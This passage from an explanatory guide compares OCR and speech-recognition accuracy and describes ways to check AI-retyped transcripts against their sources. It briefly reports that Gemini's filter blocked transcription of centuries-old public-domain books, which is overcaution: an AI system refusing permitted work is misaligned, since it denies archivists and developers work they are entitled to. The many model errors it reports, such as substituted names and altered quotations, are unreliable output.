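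For those scans, the developer can use conventional optical character recognition (OCR) software. Tesseract, a widely used free program, runs on the developer's own computer, so no provider's filter can block its output.

Newer models that read images usually make fewer errors. *When Low CER is Not Enough* compared both kinds of software on 175 pages from Uruguay's dictatorship-era archives, most of them typewritten:

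| Software | Type | Median character error rate | Mean character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General-purpose model | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| Surya | Specialised document model | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| DocTR | Conventional | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Tesseract | Conventional | 11.9% | 20.9% |

Qwen did best on a typical page, but it failed so badly on a few that its mean was worse than DocTR's. The archive's privacy rules limited the researchers to models they could run locally, so the comparison doesn't include Gemini.

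The two kinds of software also made different mistakes. Some models replaced one person or country with another, even where the image was legible, and added names to lists of people. Qwen corrected the misspelling "avejas" but not "permamentes". DocTR misread some letters but didn't seem to correct spelling. Substituted surnames are harder for a proofreader to catch than misread letters because they look normal, while a misread letter often leaves a nonsense word.

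In Gómez Rey and colleagues' test, Tesseract averaged 89.1% accuracy and a free document reader called Marker averaged 98.7%. The gap was widest on scans without a text layer, where Tesseract scored 77.2% and Marker scored 99.7%. Like Tesseract, Marker runs locally, but it uses the Surya models, so its result isn't evidence for conventional OCR.

Cleaning up OCR output with a language model can make it less accurate. Gómez Rey and colleagues tried this on the output of five tools with Qwen3-8B, a small model, and told it to keep the content exactly as it was. Accuracy fell for all five, and Marker's dropped from 98.7% to 82.8%. A larger model might do better, but a developer should test it on a few hand-corrected pages before using it on a whole collection.

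Conventional software can catch up when a developer trains it on the material. *Impact of Iterative Fine-Tuning on Transcription Accuracy in Complex Historical Sanskrit Manuscripts* (2026) describes a conventional system that at first had mixed results against Gemini 3.5 Flash. After training on three pages from each of three manuscripts, it was substantially more accurate than Gemini on all of them. Correcting three pages by hand is little work for a collection of thousands of similar pages.

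### Recordings

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which works like character error rate but counts words. In February 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released a new version of its speech test. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reports overall word error rates of 2.3% for Scribe v2, a dedicated service from ElevenLabs, 2.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 4.2% for OpenAI's Whisper Large v3. Developers can download Whisper and run it themselves. At these rates, a 10,000-word interview would have about 310 errors with Gemini 3 Flash and 420 with Whisper.

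The ranking depends on the material. Scribe had the lowest error rate on company earnings calls, at 4.1%, but Artificial Analysis (2026) put Gemini 3 Pro slightly ahead on parliamentary speeches, at 1.7% against Scribe's 1.8%. Half the weight in the firm's current index goes to speech for voice assistants, so the index may be a poor guide to accuracy on an archive of old interviews.

Systems with similar error rates on clear speech can perform very differently on whispers. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports a November test of live dictation in which Zoom's system and OpenAI's GPT-Live had word error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on quiet English. On whispered English, GPT-Live's rate rose to 8.8%, while Zoom's rose to 34.7%, almost entirely because its system left words out.

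Some speech tools also edit what people say. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe has a word error rate of 2.6% on recorded speech, according to Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*. Its smart transcription feature removes "ums" and handles self-corrections, such as when a speaker says Tuesday and then changes it to Wednesday. This is convenient for dictated messages, but a court transcript must include both days.

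### Checking text a model has retyped

A quotation is the easiest thing to check if the source is available. A program can make spaces, line breaks and quotation marks uniform in both texts, then search the source for the whole quotation. This test would have caught Perplexity's misquotation of a union leader, whose words "savage pay cuts" became "drastic pay reductions".

When the search fails, the program can look for the most similar passage and show the differences, or replace the quotation with the source's own words. A successful search proves only that the words appear in the source. A search for "safe for children" will succeed even if the source has "not safe for children", so a person still needs to read the surrounding sentence.

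For a longer transcript, a developer can count the edits between it and a reliable copy. Here is an invented line from an old letter, followed by a model's transcript:

> He shewed me a letter dated 1768.
>
> He showed me a letter, dated 1763

The transcript has two wrong characters (the "o" in "showed" and the "3" in the date), one extra character (the comma) and one missing character (the full stop), for a total of four edits. The source has 33 characters, including spaces, so the character error rate is 4/33, or about 12%. Three of the seven words are wrong, so the word error rate is 3/7, or about 43%.

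On an otherwise perfect page of 2,000 characters, the same four edits would amount to only 0.2% of the text, so a list of the differences helps a proofreader more than the percentage does.

Most archives don't have a reliable copy of every page to check a transcript against, but they can correct a sample by hand and use it to measure the error rate. For the remaining pages, they can make two transcripts with different software and have a person check where the transcripts differ. If Gemini has blocked a page, both transcripts must come from other software, such as Tesseract and an open-weight model.

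The comparison works best when the two programs make different mistakes. On the Uruguayan pages, several models invented words for an area with no readable text, but the words differed, so a comparison would have flagged the area. *When Low CER is Not Enough* suggests that conventional software and newer models may fail in different places, but says this needs more testing. Two language models could easily make the same error, such as changing "shewed" to "showed".

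The programs should also follow the same transcription rules. Old books often use the long s (ſ), and if one program keeps it while the other converts it to an ordinary s, the comparison will produce hundreds of harmless differences. *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, which tests software on 2,165 pages of natural history, scores transcripts under both rules.

When a model has rewritten a working function, the developer can check the new version by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. For the binary search that hung, a test program could build lists of zero to five numbers and search each list for every number in it and for a missing number in every gap, including both ends, for a total of 36 searches. With a time limit on each search, the version that hung would fail as soon as the list had two numbers. But the version that crashes on lists of about a billion elements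 would pass all 36.

### The same pages, photographed twice

Source Library, a digital library of early printed books, found out by accident how much a model's transcripts of the same page can vary. Someone had photographed some pages more than once during digitisation, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the model that also blocked the centuries-old public-domain books, had transcribed each photograph with the same prompt. Source Library's *How Consistent Is AI OCR?* (2026) compares 1,448 pairs of these transcripts from 201 books, mostly in Latin, German, Dutch and French.

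Source Library measured the similarity of each pair of transcripts by counting the character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer one, and subtracting the result from 100%. The median similarity was 98.2%, and the transcripts were identical in 19.8% of pairs. The median share of distinct words that appeared in both transcripts was 96.3%.

The mean character similarity was only 91.9%, because 132 pairs scored 80% or less. Most of these were blank pages, endpapers or bindings. Typically, one transcript marked the page as blank and the other described the paper. Handwritten notes in the margins also caused some differences, when the model transcribed them from one photograph but not the other.

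Source Library attributes the variation to the photographs. But it doesn't report transcribing the same photograph twice, so some of the variation could come from the model's random sampling. The books also came from a single collection and were photographed with the same equipment, and different scanners might produce larger differences.

The median pair of transcripts differed by 1.8%, but that isn't an error rate. A model can misread a damaged date the same way each time, so both transcripts contain the same mistake. Some differences also aren't errors, as with the blank pages.

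Source Library treats the 1.8% as the minimum error rate, but the rate could be half that. Suppose two transcripts of a 1,000-character page differ by 18 edits. Correcting all the errors in the first and then adding all the errors in the second would turn one into the other, so the two must have at least 18 errors between them. Each could have nine, an error rate of 0.9%. There is no upper limit, because both could share any number of other errors.

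### Errors without a filter

Models also make copying errors when no filter is involved. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models a document and asked them to reproduce one passage from it exactly. The best of the three commercial models they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, succeeded on 56% of 141 contract tasks and averaged 82% across contracts, scientific papers, code and random strings. The other two, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were small, older models and did worse on average.

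Starting or stopping in the wrong place counted as a failure. DeepSeek copied 99.2% of the random strings perfectly, so its trouble with contracts probably came more from finding where a clause starts and ends, or from the required output format, than from copying the words. Numbering the clauses in advance would remove the need to find those boundaries.

Summaries also contain errors. Li and Shi asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to review a 42-minute talk in which the speaker gave a typical vocabulary size for a language model as "a couple ten thousand tokens". The review changed this to about 10,000, one of 13 claims that the recording didn't support. When asked only for a transcript, the model got the sentence right. When it wrote the review from that transcript instead of the audio, the number of unsupported claims fell to three. Transcribing first and then writing from the transcript reduced unsupported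 claims in 18 of the study's 21 tests.

A workaround is responsible only for the errors it adds to those the service usually makes. To measure them, a developer can take some pages that the service doesn't block, prepare a hand-corrected transcript, and compare it with the service's output with the usual settings and with the workaround. If the character error rate is 0.8% with the usual settings and 1.1% with the workaround, the workaround adds 0.3 percentage points. Blocked pages may be easier or harder to read than these, so the developer should also check a few blocked pages by hand.
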